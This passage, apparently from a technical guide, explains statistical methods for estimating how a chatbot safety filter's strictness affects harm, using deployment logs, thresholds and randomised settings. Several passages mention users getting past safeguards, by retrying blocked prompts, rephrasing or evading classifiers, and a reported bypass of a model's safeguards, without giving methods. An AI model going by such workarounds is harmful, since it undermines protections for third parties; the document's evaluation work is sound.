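| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.35 |

At a density of 0.01, a single harmful conversation can raise the estimate by more than the true harm rate. At a density of 0.001, about 90% of logs contain no harmful high-risk conversation in the window, so the estimate will usually be too low and its reported standard error too small.

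When the density is zero, there are no rows to weight. Suppose the operator of the first section's invented log had sent all 60,000 high-risk conversations to the strict setting, where 600 of them were harmful, and had left the low-risk conversations unchanged. The true harm rate at the lenient setting would still be 0.472%, but the log would have no high-risk conversations at that setting from which to estimate their 4% harm rate.

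Inverse weighting would now return 0.9 × 0.08% = 0.072%, which counts the high-risk conversations as harmless. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments*, prove that this bias remains even if the analyst knows the true density, because the weighted average includes only the kinds of conversation that ran at settings near t.

An outcome model fills the gap with a prediction, which depends on the type of model:

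- A decision tree that splits first on the setting predicts 0.08% for high-risk conversations at the lenient setting, because only low-risk conversations ran there. The overall estimate is 0.080%.
- A tree that splits first on risk predicts 1%, the rate for high-risk conversations at the strict setting. The overall estimate is 0.172%.
- A model in which the setting multiplies every group's harm rate by the same factor predicts 4%. The overall estimate is 0.472%, which is correct only because the invented harm rates happen to follow that pattern.

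All three models fit the logged harm rates perfectly, so we can't use cross-validation to choose between them. The doubly robust estimator doesn't help either, because its correction requires high-risk rows at the lenient setting. Each estimate would have a 95% interval of only about ±0.007 percentage points, because the formula accounts for random error in the low-risk rows but not for error in the guess about the high-risk ones.

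Ring and Schomaker saw similar behaviour in simulations with 350 rows and one yes-or-no covariate. When the two groups' treatments barely overlapped, a regression model whose assumptions matched the truth did well, while a doubly robust estimator missed the true curve where data were sparse. When there was a gap between the two groups' treatments, both were far off. When the groups overlapped well, there was still one region that only one group had reached. The estimates were accurate there, but Ring and Schomaker attribute this to luck because the trend continued into that region.

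### Checking the log for support

The analyst can start by estimating the density f(t|x) for every conversation at each setting on the grid and plotting the lowest percentiles. A fixed cutoff for low density is hard to justify because the density depends on the setting's units. A density of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.008 if the operator records the same setting from 0 to 100.

Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, avoid this by finding, for each kind of conversation, the region of highest density that contains a chosen share of its settings, such as 95%. If the 95% region for enterprise conversations runs from 0.25 to 0.45, a setting of 0.6 has no support for them. The non-overlap ratio at a setting t is the share of all traffic whose region excludes t, and one minus this ratio is the share with support.

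The analyst should check the number of rows as well as the ratio, because a kind of conversation has a 95% region whether the log contains 20 examples of it or 20 million. Calculating the ratio separately for risky conversations is also worthwhile, because a small unsupported share of traffic can account for most of the harm. In the altered log, 90% of traffic has support at the lenient setting, but the other 10% would produce 85% of the harm there.

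Another common check is the effective sample size, which shows how many equally weighted rows would be as informative as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², with wᵢ = K_h(Tᵢ − t) / f̂(t|Xᵢ)

The effective sample size can be large even when the log has little data on high-risk conversations. In the log of a million conversations, it falls from about 83,000 when the high-risk density is 1 to about 7,600 when the density is 0.01, but at 0.01 it is only 83 for the high-risk conversations alone. It also fails to detect a complete gap. In the altered log, which has no high-risk conversations at the lenient setting, the 490,000 low-risk conversations at that setting all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 490,000. The sum of the weights does reveal the gap. It should be close to 600,000, the number of rows in the log, but it is only 540,000, and the missing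 10% are the high-risk conversations.

Ring and Schomaker's diagnostic requires no fitted model. For each conversation, it changes the setting to the one of interest and counts the logged conversations near that new position, giving distant ones less weight. As a rule of thumb, a logged conversation counts as half a data point if it differs by one standard deviation in one covariate, or by half a standard deviation in the setting. They applied the diagnostic to 58 children taking an HIV drug, with a blood concentration of 1 mg per litre as the setting of interest. Four children had fewer than four effective data points, including the only three in the sample who had not taken the drug as prescribed. Because the diagnostic doesn't use the outcome, an analyst can revise the question after seeing its result without steering towards a preferred answer. With 1,025 covariates, however, almost no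 conversation has close neighbours, so an operator would have to apply it to a few summaries such as risk score, account type and month.

### Trimming to conversations with support

If some conversations lack support at t, the analyst can leave them out. The trimmed curve answers a narrower question, namely what the harm rate would be at t among conversations that had a reasonable chance of running there:

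β_trim(t) = E[Y(t) | f(t|X) > c]

*Causal Effect Estimation after Propensity Score Trimming with Continuous Treatments* (Branson, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) derives a doubly robust estimator for a smoothed version of this curve. It replaces the sharp cutoff with a weight for each conversation that rises from near 0 to near 1 as the density passes c. The density model now determines which conversations are in the population as well as the weights, so a good outcome model can't make up for a poor density model. In simulations with small densities, the untrimmed doubly robust estimator had large errors and unreliable intervals, while the trimmed one did well if the prediction models were reasonably accurate.

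The trimmed population can differ between settings. The table shows the effect of this in the altered log, along with the feasible curve described below.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| True harm curve | 0.472% | 0.118% |
| Trimmed separately at each setting | 0.080% | 0.118% |
| Trimmed to one common population | 0.080% | 0.020% |
| Feasible curve | 0.172% | 0.118% |

Trimming separately makes strictness appear to increase harm, because the estimates include the high-risk conversations only at the strict setting. Branson and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in data on smoking and medical spending for 8,263 Americans. Without trimming, their estimates were very unstable at low levels of smoking. Trimming stabilised them, but the people who remained at those levels were much younger than the full sample. Branson and colleagues recommend plotting how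 the trimmed population differs from the full one at each treatment value.

Using the same population at every setting avoids the reversal. Colangelo and Lee suggest excluding anyone whose density is low at any treatment value, but when Branson and colleagues tried this on the smoking data, it removed almost everyone. Comparing only two or three settings would keep more of the log.

A single global threshold also applies to the conversations that the common-population result excludes, so an operator choosing one needs a further assumption about those conversations. If harm never rises with strictness, high-risk conversations in the altered log must have a harm rate of at least 1% at the lenient setting, which makes the overall rate at that setting at least 0.172%. This lower bound is valid but far below the true rate of 0.472%.

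### Using the nearest supported setting

Bao and Schomaker keep everyone in the population and change the setting instead. Their feasible dose-response curve assigns t to each conversation if t has support for that kind, and otherwise assigns the nearest setting that does. Writing d(t,x) for the assigned setting, the curve is

β_feasible(t) = E[γ(d(t,X), X)]

This curve was developed for an HIV drug, which some children metabolise so slowly that very low blood concentrations are unrealistic for them. It shows what would happen if doctors aimed for a given concentration and each child got as close to it as possible.

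In the altered log, aiming for the lenient setting moves the low-risk conversations there and leaves the high-risk ones at the strict setting. The harm rate is 0.9 × 0.08% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.172%. Going from lenient to strict appears to prevent 0.054 percentage points of harm instead of the true 0.354. A feasible curve tends to flatten towards the extremes because fewer conversations move. An operator could mistake this for evidence that the setting no longer affects harm. Plotting the average assigned setting against t, as Bao and Schomaker's software does, shows where this happens.

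In simulations with 1,000 rows, the feasible curve was easier to estimate than the standard one where support was poor. But Bao and Schomaker measured each estimate against its own target, so the smaller errors don't mean the feasible estimate was closer to β(t). Their estimator also isn't doubly robust. It relies on the outcome model and uses the density model to determine which settings have support.

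An operator that applies one threshold to everyone can't use the feasible curve where the assigned settings differ much from t, because its threshold would also apply to high-risk conversations. The drug example is different because a child's metabolism limits the drug concentration. The curve is directly useful to an operator that plans to keep its exceptions, for example by relaxing the filter for most accounts while keeping risky ones near their present setting.

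### Adding up slopes

Zhang, Chen and Giessing (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition*, try to recover the original harm curve. At each setting s, they estimate how quickly harm changes among the conversations that ran there:

θ(s) = E[∂γ(s,X)/∂s | T = s]

They then start from each conversation's logged outcome and add up the slopes between its own setting and t:

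β(t) = E[ Y + ∫ θ(s) ds ], with the integral running from T to t

A conversation need not have had any chance of running at t, as long as the log lets us estimate slopes at every setting between its own and t. We must also assume that the average slope among conversations that ran at each setting s equals the average slope for all traffic at s. This holds if the setting and the covariates have separate, additive effects, so that Y(t) = m(t) + η(X) + ε. Zhang and colleagues simulated 2,000 rows from such a model, in which each kind of case received only a narrow range of treatments. Averaging an outcome model's predictions gave unstable results at some treatment levels, while the curve obtained by integrating slopes followed the true curve.

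Harm rates are unlikely to be additive, because a filter can prevent more harm in high-risk conversations than in low-risk ones. Suppose 10% of conversations are high-risk and ran at settings between 0.5 and 0.7, while the rest are low-risk and ran between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose also that loosening the setting from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the harm rate from 0.02% to 0.08% in low-risk conversations and from 1% to 4% in high-risk ones. Overall harm would rise by 0.354 percentage points. The method would predict a rise of only 0.06 points, about a sixth of the true figure, because its slopes between 0.3 and 0.5 come only from low-risk conversations.

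Zhang and Chen extend the approach to inverse weighting and doubly robust estimation of the slope, but keep the additive model. Both versions require the setting to vary at least a little for every kind of conversation. A deterministic rule produces no such variation, so the slope cannot be estimated, and Zhang and colleagues can offer only bounds, even under the additive model.

An operator choosing one global threshold can use the result if the assumption is plausible. Where the log covers several kinds of conversation over the same range of settings, the analyst can compare their slopes. If the slopes for risky and ordinary prompts clearly differ there, the operator should not rely on the integrated curve elsewhere.

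### Making every setting slightly stricter

An analyst can ask what would happen if each conversation ran slightly stricter than it did, instead of what would happen if every conversation ran at 0.6. Statisticians call such a change a modified treatment policy. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies*, give two main examples. A *shift* raises each setting by δ where the new value is possible for that kind of conversation, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A *floor* raises every setting below some value to that value. In their example, people who exercise less than 30 minutes a day start exercising for 30.

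The overlap condition for a policy that shifts settings is weaker than the one for the harm curve. If conversations of kind x ran at setting t, some must also have run at the setting the policy moves them to. For example, if the policy only moves enterprise accounts from 0.3 to 0.32, the log must include some enterprise accounts at 0.32 but doesn't need any at 0.7.

Hejazi, Díaz and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Estimation of Modified Treatment Policy Effects*, set out the weight that the doubly robust correction uses for a shift. For a shift that moves every conversation, it is

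f(T − δ | X) / f(T | X)

The weight compares how common the logged setting would be after the shift with how common it was before. Suppose the settings for one kind of conversation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. A shift of 0.02 then reduces the effective sample size by 15%, and a shift of 0.1 reduces it by more than 98%. Because the weight contains no kernel, the estimate's error can shrink like 1/√n, which is faster than the error in the estimated harm curve shrinks.

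A floor loses this advantage if the setting is continuous, because it moves many conversations to exactly the same value. The weight there would be infinite, so the analyst needs a kernel again. Ring and Schomaker caution that modified policies are "not a panacea". In their simulations, floors lost support once they moved one group beyond the treatments it had received. Shifts that left a case unchanged when it would have moved that far kept good support throughout. But a large shift of that kind may move almost nobody, so an operator should report the share of conversations the policy moves.

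An operator that uses different settings for different accounts or regions could implement a small shift directly. An operator choosing one global threshold can use the estimated effect of that shift to tell whether slightly more strictness would reduce harm from present levels, but not to find the harm rate at any particular threshold.

A floor is more useful for a global threshold. If the new threshold is at least as strict as every setting in the log, raising everyone to it is the same as running all traffic there, so the result is β(t). In the altered log, every kind of conversation has some rows at the strict setting, so the operator can estimate that moving everyone there would lower the harm rate from the logged 0.167% to 0.118%. The missing high-risk rows at the lenient setting don't matter for this decision, though they would if the operator wanted to loosen the filter.

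Estimating the effect of even a small shift in the setting requires some variation in the log. If every conversation ran at 0.60, only replay or new data can show what the stricter setting of 0.62 would do.

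## Using cutoffs, chance and deliberate randomisation

Even if every conversation in a log ran at the same filter threshold, we can still compare requests that scored just below it with requests that scored just above it. Suppose the filter blocks requests that score 0.80 or more. It passes a request scoring 0.799 and blocks one scoring 0.801, although the two are almost equally risky. Small details of wording decide which side of the threshold such requests fall on, so blocking is close to random there. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

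### Where a filter's decisions are as good as random

Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, work out which effects an analyst can learn from the data that a decision rule produces. Let A(x) be the probability that the filter blocks a request with inputs x. For a fixed threshold, A(x) is always 0 or 1. The *approximate propensity score* is the average blocking probability in a neighbourhood of x, as that neighbourhood shrinks:

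p^A(x) = lim(δ→0) of the average of A over all points within δ of x

With a threshold of 0.80, the approximate propensity score is 0 for a request scoring 0.70, because the filter passes everything in a small enough neighbourhood around that score. It is 1 at 0.90, and 0.5 at exactly 0.80. If the filter instead blocked a random half of the requests between 0.75 and 0.85, the approximate propensity score would be 0.5 inside that band, and 0.25 and 0.75 at its lower and upper edges, the averages of the values on either side.

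The effect of a block at x can be identified from the log only if p^A(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. If it is 0, the filter passed every similar request, so there are no blocked requests to compare, and if it is 1, there are no answered ones. Otherwise, the log contains both blocked and answered requests arbitrarily close to x. If expected harm changes smoothly with x, the difference in average harm between these two groups is the effect of the block. Hidden confounders do not bias this comparison, because the filter's decisions depend only on its inputs and any randomisation the operator adds.

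To estimate the effect, the analyst draws many random points within a small distance δ of each request, runs the filter on them and records the share it blocks. With a single score s and threshold c, this share is (s − c)/(2δ) + ½ for scores within δ of the threshold. If c = 0.80 and δ = 0.05, the share is 0.4 for a request scoring 0.79 and 0.7 for one scoring 0.82. The analyst keeps the requests whose share is strictly between 0 and 1, and regresses harm on whether the request was blocked, controlling for the share. If the filter combines several scores, the same procedure estimates the average effect along the whole border between passed and blocked requests.

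Narita and Yata used the method to study American COVID-19 relief funding, which a formula allocated to hospitals according to their characteristics. A simple regression suggested that each extra $1 million allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. When they controlled for the approximate propensity score, their estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 *fewer* patients, and they concluded that the funding had little effect.

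### From the jump at the threshold to the slope of the harm curve

With p, m and r as before (the density of scores, and the shares of requests that end in harm after an answer and after a block), the harm rate at threshold c is

H(c) = ∫₀^c m(s) p(s) ds + ∫_c^1 r(s) p(s) ds

Raising c slightly moves the requests that score c from the second integral to the first, so

dH/dc = p(c) × (m(c) − r(c))

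Because t = 1 − c, this is the slope of the harm curve given earlier, with the sign reversed. A log with a single threshold supplies every term. The number of requests scoring near c gives p(c), the harm rate just below the threshold gives m(c), and the rate just above gives r(c). Ghosh and Wager (2025), in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs*, prove a general version of this result. It requires that p, m and r are continuous at c and that the scores and potential outcomes don't depend on where the threshold is.

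Suppose that in the replay example, 13 of every 100,000 requests fall in each 0.01 of score near the threshold of 0.80. Suppose also that 20% of requests just below the threshold end in harm, compared with 5% just above it, where some users rephrase the request and succeed. Raising the threshold to 0.81 would then add about 13 × (0.20 − 0.05) ≈ 2 harmful conversations per 100,000. For direct harm alone, r is zero, so only the harm rate just below the threshold is needed. Comparing the rates on both sides also accounts for users' reactions, provided that Y includes harm from retries.

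A single threshold gives only the slope at that threshold. The log contains no comparison at scores of 0.60 or 0.95, where the approximate propensity score is 0 or 1, and *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) notes that effects far from a cutoff cannot be learned without further assumptions. The local slope can also be imprecise. In a log of 100,000 requests, about 130 would fall within 0.05 of the threshold, so the 15-point jump would have a margin of error of at least ±11 percentage points.

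### Users who come back, and users who adapt

A block can change what the same user asks next, and therefore the scores of later requests. Ghosh and Wager extend the method to handle this. For each request, the analyst adds up the user's harm and, separately, the user's blocks from then on, giving less weight to later ones. Dividing the jump in total harm at the threshold by the jump in total blocks gives the change in harm per additional block if the threshold moves permanently. In one of their simulations, with 12 decisions per case, the immediate effect of treatment was 1 and the full effect was about 3.

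Neither version measures how people respond to the threshold itself. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, examine a scholarship experiment in Malawi, where pupils in one group could win about $9.70 by scoring in the top 15% on an exam. Around the cutoff, winning the money appeared to improve later test scores. But being in the scheme appeared to lower them by more than twice as much, perhaps because the target discouraged pupils. The estimated overall effect was negative. Similarly, users who know that a filter is strict might stop asking borderline questions or disguise all their requests. Users just above and just below the threshold face the same filter, so comparing them misses this response.

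### What several thresholds add

If a filter has had several thresholds, over time or for different account tiers, the analyst can estimate a slope at each one. The log also contains both answered and blocked requests at scores between those thresholds.

Suppose a filter blocks free accounts at scores of 0.70 and above, and enterprise accounts at 0.80 and above. At a score of 0.75, the model answers enterprise users, and 11% of those conversations end in harm. The filter blocks free users, and 2% of their conversations end in harm. The 9-point difference mixes the effect of the block with differences between the two groups. Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, separate them by assuming that the gap between the groups' harm rates when the model answers is the same at every score. Suppose that just below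 0.70, where the model answers both groups, the harm rates are 12% for free accounts and 8% for enterprise accounts. Adding this 4-point gap to the 11% gives an estimated harm rate of 15% for free accounts at 0.75 if the model had answered, so the block lowers their harm rate by an estimated 13 points.

If the ratio between the groups stayed constant instead, the estimate would be 16.5% and the block would lower the harm rate by 14.5 percentage points. The analyst can check which pattern fits better only at scores below 0.70.

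Using thresholds that change over time requires a similar assumption about how users and prompts changed. *Regression Discontinuity Design with Many Thresholds* (2021) adds a condition called policy invariance, under which people's response to a treatment does not depend on the rule that assigned it. Without some such restriction, we cannot predict the effect of a new threshold from data on old ones. Imai and colleagues relax policy invariance by comparing groups with randomly assigned thresholds, but then need assumptions about how people's ranks in the score distribution compare under the two thresholds. They suggest treating threshold changes between adjacent cohorts as approximately random if the cohorts are otherwise alike.

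### Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied a regression discontinuity design to 412 million public Facebook comments, written in English by about 1.3 million adult users in the United States between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors. If those authors had a recent violation, it also suspended them for a day.

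User reports led to the deletion of some comments that scored below the threshold, and other systems exempted some that scored above it. In such a *fuzzy* design, the analyst divides the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the probability of treatment. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.06 per user, the effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations per user. This estimate applies only to comments whose deletion depended on the threshold.

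For each thread and each user, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold and counted what followed. The table gives their estimates with 95% intervals. "Violations" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

| | Average just below the deletion threshold | Effect of deletion | Effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments, threads of up to 20 comments | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | 0.7 (−1.9 to 3.4) |
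| Later violations, same threads | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| Posts and comments in 7 days, users without a recent violation | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.6 (−1.4 to 0.3) |
| Violations in 7 days, same users | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |

In short threads, deletion also reduced later violations by people other than the original author, by 0.88. This was partly because the threads received fewer comments, but violations per remaining comment also fell by roughly 30%. There was no clear effect in threads with more than 20 comments, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a large one.

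In the 28 days after a deletion, users without a recent violation had 0.19 fewer violations, while the estimated fall in their posts and comments had shrunk to 2.0. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred rule-breaking for longer than it deterred commenting. But the 28-day interval for the change in posts and comments runs from −10.1 to 6.1, so the recovery in activity is uncertain.

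The design passed the usual checks. Scores did not bunch on one side of a threshold, as they would if users had reworded comments to stay just below it. Comments on either side had similar histories before the intervention, and small changes in bandwidth did not alter the findings.

The study's main limitation for estimating a harm curve is that it measures effects only at the two thresholds Facebook was using. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so the deletion estimates compare deletion with hiding. The effect of deleting a comment rather than leaving it up could be larger. The outcome includes only violations that Facebook caught, so if some users learned to evade the classifier after a deletion, their behaviour would appear to have improved.

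Two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users, support the finding on hiding (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*). In the second trial, Nextdoor hid posts and comments with a toxicity score of 0.70 or more from half the users, which cut those users' views of offensive posts by 95%. The trial found no significant change in how often users visited, how much they read or how much they posted. Offensive posting didn't change significantly either, but it was so rare that the trial could reliably detect only changes of at least about half the average number of offensive comments.

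Grüning and Katsaros argue that deletion changed behaviour on Facebook because users received a notice when their content was deleted, but could not tell when it was hidden. If so, chatbot users may react more to an outright refusal than to a setting that silently removes detail from answers.

### Randomising the setting

Operators can also create random variation on purpose, which gives them more control than the randomness already present in how a chatbot samples its replies. Suppose an operator draws each user's threshold at random, evenly between 0.75 and 0.85, and logs the draw. Within that range, two of the conditions for estimating the harm curve then hold by design:

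- *Overlap.* The density f(t|x) is 10 for every kind of conversation at every setting in the range.
- *Unconfoundedness.* The setting depends only on a random number that has nothing to do with the user or the prompt, so it is unrelated even to confounders that the log lacks.

The analyst also knows f rather than estimating it, so errors in the outcome model do not bias the doubly robust estimator. A better outcome model still makes the estimate more precise. The kernel still causes smoothing bias, and there is still no overlap outside the range.

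Randomising the threshold widens the region where the approximate propensity score is useful. A request scoring 0.78 is blocked if its user's threshold is 0.78 or lower, which happens 30% of the time, so its approximate propensity score is 0.3. The propensity score is strictly between 0 and 1 throughout the band, so the analyst can trace the harm curve across it instead of estimating a single slope.

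Even a narrow band of settings can be informative. Suppose a million independent conversations run in this band, the harm rate is 0.1% in the middle, and it halves from the most lenient end to the strictest. The harm rates in the two halves of the band would then differ by 0.035 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.013 points.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes a large experiment of this type on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Bing showed an advertisement above the search results only if its score exceeded a cutoff called a reserve. For five weeks, on 22 million result pages, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. Analysts then estimated the results of other reserves by weighting each page by a ratio of densities, as for the shifts in the previous section, but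 here they knew both densities.

Bing checked the estimates on a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the predictions. Intervals widened sharply for reserves outside the range the experiment covered. Randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements compared with a group without it, but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

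Bing randomised each page view separately because the analysts wanted to exclude users' reactions. Doing the same for a safety filter would be a mistake, because users could retry blocked prompts. If the threshold were redrawn for every request, a prompt scoring 0.80 would have a 50% chance of passing each time, and a user who tried it three times would have an 87.5% chance of getting it through at least once. Assigning each user one threshold for the whole experiment prevents this and lets the estimate include users' reactions, although people with several accounts could still get several thresholds.

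The operator can also randomly vary the setting slightly around its present value in each account tier, for example by ±0.02 around 0.3 for enterprise accounts and 0.5 for free ones. This is enough to estimate the effect of a small shift but, as Rothenhäusler and Yu show in *Incremental Causal Effects* (2019), generally not the full harm curve. Randomisation doesn't correct errors in the harm labels or stop one user's setting from affecting another user's outcomes, as when a user with a lenient filter shares an answer.

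### The cost of loosening and tightening

Randomising above and below the present threshold makes the filter looser for some users and stricter for others. In the replay log, where the threshold is 0.80, suppose the operator gave a random tenth of traffic a threshold of 0.90 and another tenth 0.60. Per 100,000 requests, the looser threshold (0.90) would let through about 12 more. Two to five of those answers would be harmful if the harmful share were between 15% and 40%, the two guesses used earlier. The stricter threshold (0.60) would block 30 more requests, preventing four or five harmful answers and refusing about 25 harmless requests.

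Refusing harmless requests has a real downside. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated direct refusals far below full answers, and rated refusals with an explanation somewhat higher than direct ones. But tightening the setting mostly harms the users themselves, whereas a harmful answer can injure people who never used the chatbot and did not agree to an experiment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise this objection to randomising moderation and add that malicious users could exploit the unmoderated group.

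Tie-breaker designs limit the harm by randomising only near the threshold. The filter always blocks above an upper cutoff, never blocks below a lower one, and blocks at random in between. One argument for such a band is that risk scores are imperfect, so small differences between them may mean little. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) reports that the loss from randomising grows with the square of the band's width if the benefit of treatment rises steadily with the score. A wider band includes more cases, and the right decision was clearer in the added ones. Halving the width therefore cuts the loss to a quarter, but also provides less information. In an example with evenly spread scores, randomising everyone is four times as statistically efficient as using a single cutoff.

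The payments company Stripe has accepted a limited amount of harm to evaluate its fraud filter. Manapat explains in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* that the filter lets through a small random share of high-scoring payments and logs each payment's probability of being let through. That probability is highest just above the threshold and close to zero for the most suspicious payments. Weighting each payment let through by the inverse of its probability gives an estimate of the total fraud among high-scoring payments. In an example where every high-scoring payment has a 5% chance of being let through, 4,000 frauds among those let through imply 80,000 in total. Manapat suggests setting a budget for the fraud this allows, such as $10,000 a month.

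A budget makes sense for fraud, because the losses are in money and the company can cap or repay them. It is much harder to justify for instructions that could help someone kill people. The operator can judge answers to those requests without delivering them, as described earlier. By deliberately loosening the setting, the operator would learn only what users do with the answers, which is rarely worth the risk when the harm is severe.

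Randomly tightening the filter is easier to defend than loosening it, and it measures reactions to stricter settings that replay misses. If the operator has already decided to make the filter stricter for everyone, it can start with randomly chosen users. The others keep their existing protection and get the stricter filter after a short delay.

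## How unconfoundedness fails in deployment data

Unless the operator randomised them, the settings in a deployment log usually had a reason, such as an attack, a customer's preference or a suspicious account. Unconfoundedness then requires X to record every such reason that also affects harm. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem with routers, which send each query to one of several language models. If a router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model looks worse than it is. The paper treats it as an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context is enough to correct for such choices.

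We can often work out the direction of the bias even when we can't measure it. For a straight-line model, Dawoud and El-Shamy (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, give the standard formula. If harm changes by τ per unit of the setting and by γ per unit of an omitted variable U, a regression of harm on T and X converges to

τ + γ × Cov(T, U | X) / Var(T | X)

The second term is the bias. Suppose U raises harm. If settings tend to be stricter where U is high, strictness looks less protective than it is, or even harmful. If they tend to be looser there, strictness looks more protective. A variable that affects harm but is unrelated to the setting causes no bias, so X need not include it.

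### Settings tightened in response to attacks

During an attack, many people try to get round the safeguards at once. This raises harm and gives the operator a reason to tighten the filter. The direction of the bias depends on when the operator tightens and relaxes the filter. Suppose the harm rate at the lenient setting is 0.10% on quiet days and 0.40% on attack days, and the strict setting always halves it. An attack lasts ten days, and the operator tightens the filter after three.

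- If the operator relaxes the filter as soon as the attack ends, the seven strict days average 0.20%. The lenient days of that period, 27 quiet ones and three with attacks, average 0.13%. Strictness appears to raise harm by about half.
- If the operator keeps the strict setting for 30 days and compares them with the three days before, the rate falls from 0.40% to 0.085%, or by 79%. Much of that fall would have happened anyway, because the attack ended.

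Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a real response of this kind. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June 2026, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. It restored access on 1 July. A before-and-after analysis would compare the first few days after the model's launch with July, when the mix of users may have been different.

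To fix this, the log must include the time and reason for each change and the evidence that the security team acted on, such as reports of new bypasses or counts of known attack prompts. The analyst can then compare settings at the same level of alert. If the team always tightened the filter immediately at a given level, there is no overlap at that level. Delays in responding can restore some overlap. For example, an alert late on a Friday might wait until Monday for reasons unrelated to its severity, so the log would include a weekend of conversations under the lenient setting during an attack.

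### Customers who choose their own strictness

Developers who build on a company's model can often set its filters. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes four levels, from none to high, for each category of harm, and customers can choose different levels for prompts and answers. Google leaves the adjustable Gemini filters off by default and suggests that someone writing video-game dialogue might accept more content rated as dangerous. So the type of product affects both the setting and what users ask for.

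The bias can go in either direction. The developer of a children's homework app might choose a strict setting and receive few dangerous requests, which would make strictness look more protective than it is. A company that tightened its filter after a scandal may still have the users who caused it, which would make strictness look less protective. Account tiers can also cause bias. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life-science professionals more permissive safeguards for biology. If verification screens out malicious users, the permissive setting will look safer than it would be if everyone had it.

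The log should record each customer's industry, intended use and standing instructions to the model, along with who changed the setting and when. Adding the customer's identity to X accounts for every stable difference between customers. But the analyst can then learn only from customers whose setting changed, and some of them will have changed it because harm rose. Recording whether each value was chosen or left at the default helps with this problem. When the provider changes the default, the setting changes for customers who never touched it, at a time they didn't choose. Customers who kept a value they had chosen show how harm was changing anyway.

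### Signals that nobody kept

A rule may set strictness using information that never reaches the log, such as a failed payment, an IP address's reputation or a moderator's note. These signals usually point to riskier users, so conversations under strict settings are more dangerous than lenient ones with the same X, which makes strictness look less protective than it is. The next section covers an advertising example, Facebook's unlogged auction data.

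Logs can also omit choices that users make. One of Kireyev's two sources, LMSYS, let people adjust the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, but its public log omits the values they chose. Temperature can affect whether the model refuses a given prompt, and people who adjust it may also be more persistent. The other source, WildChat, recorded the temperature, and at least 99.6% of conversations in each data set ran at the default, so temperature could hardly have biased the WildChat estimates.

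Logs can also lose information after they are recorded. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists a mandatory 30-day retention period for traffic to both models. If an operator deletes prompts when such a period ends, an analyst who later suspects a confounder can't measure it from the text.

If a rule combines, say, 40 signals into one index and sets the strictness from that index plus some random variation, the operator can store the index instead of the raw signals. Among conversations with the same index, the signals have no further influence on the setting. The operator has to save the index when the rule sets the strictness, because the signals may have changed by the time anyone recalculates it.

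### Intent that the text does not reveal

Two people can type the same question about growing a bacterium, one to make a vaccine and the other to make a weapon. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Harmless people can also look risky. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, many participants felt their intentions had been misjudged when a chatbot refused a request. One was discussing how alcohol affects people as they age when the model replied that it could not give medical advice.

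Intent confounds the harm curve only if it is also related to the setting. An abuse team might use information from outside the log to put suspicious accounts on a strict setting, or malicious users might look for a lenient product. The following invented log contains a million conversations, all with the same X. The user has malicious intent in 20,000 (2%), but the log does not record this. The abuse team has moved 80% of these conversations to the strict setting, and the rest of the log is evenly split between settings.

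| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious intent | 490,000, of which 98 harmful (0.02%) | 490,000, of which 49 harmful (0.01%) |
| Malicious intent | 4,000, of which 400 harmful (10%) | 16,000, of which 800 harmful (5%) |
| Harm rate in the log | 0.101% | 0.168% |
| True harm curve | 0.220% | 0.110% |

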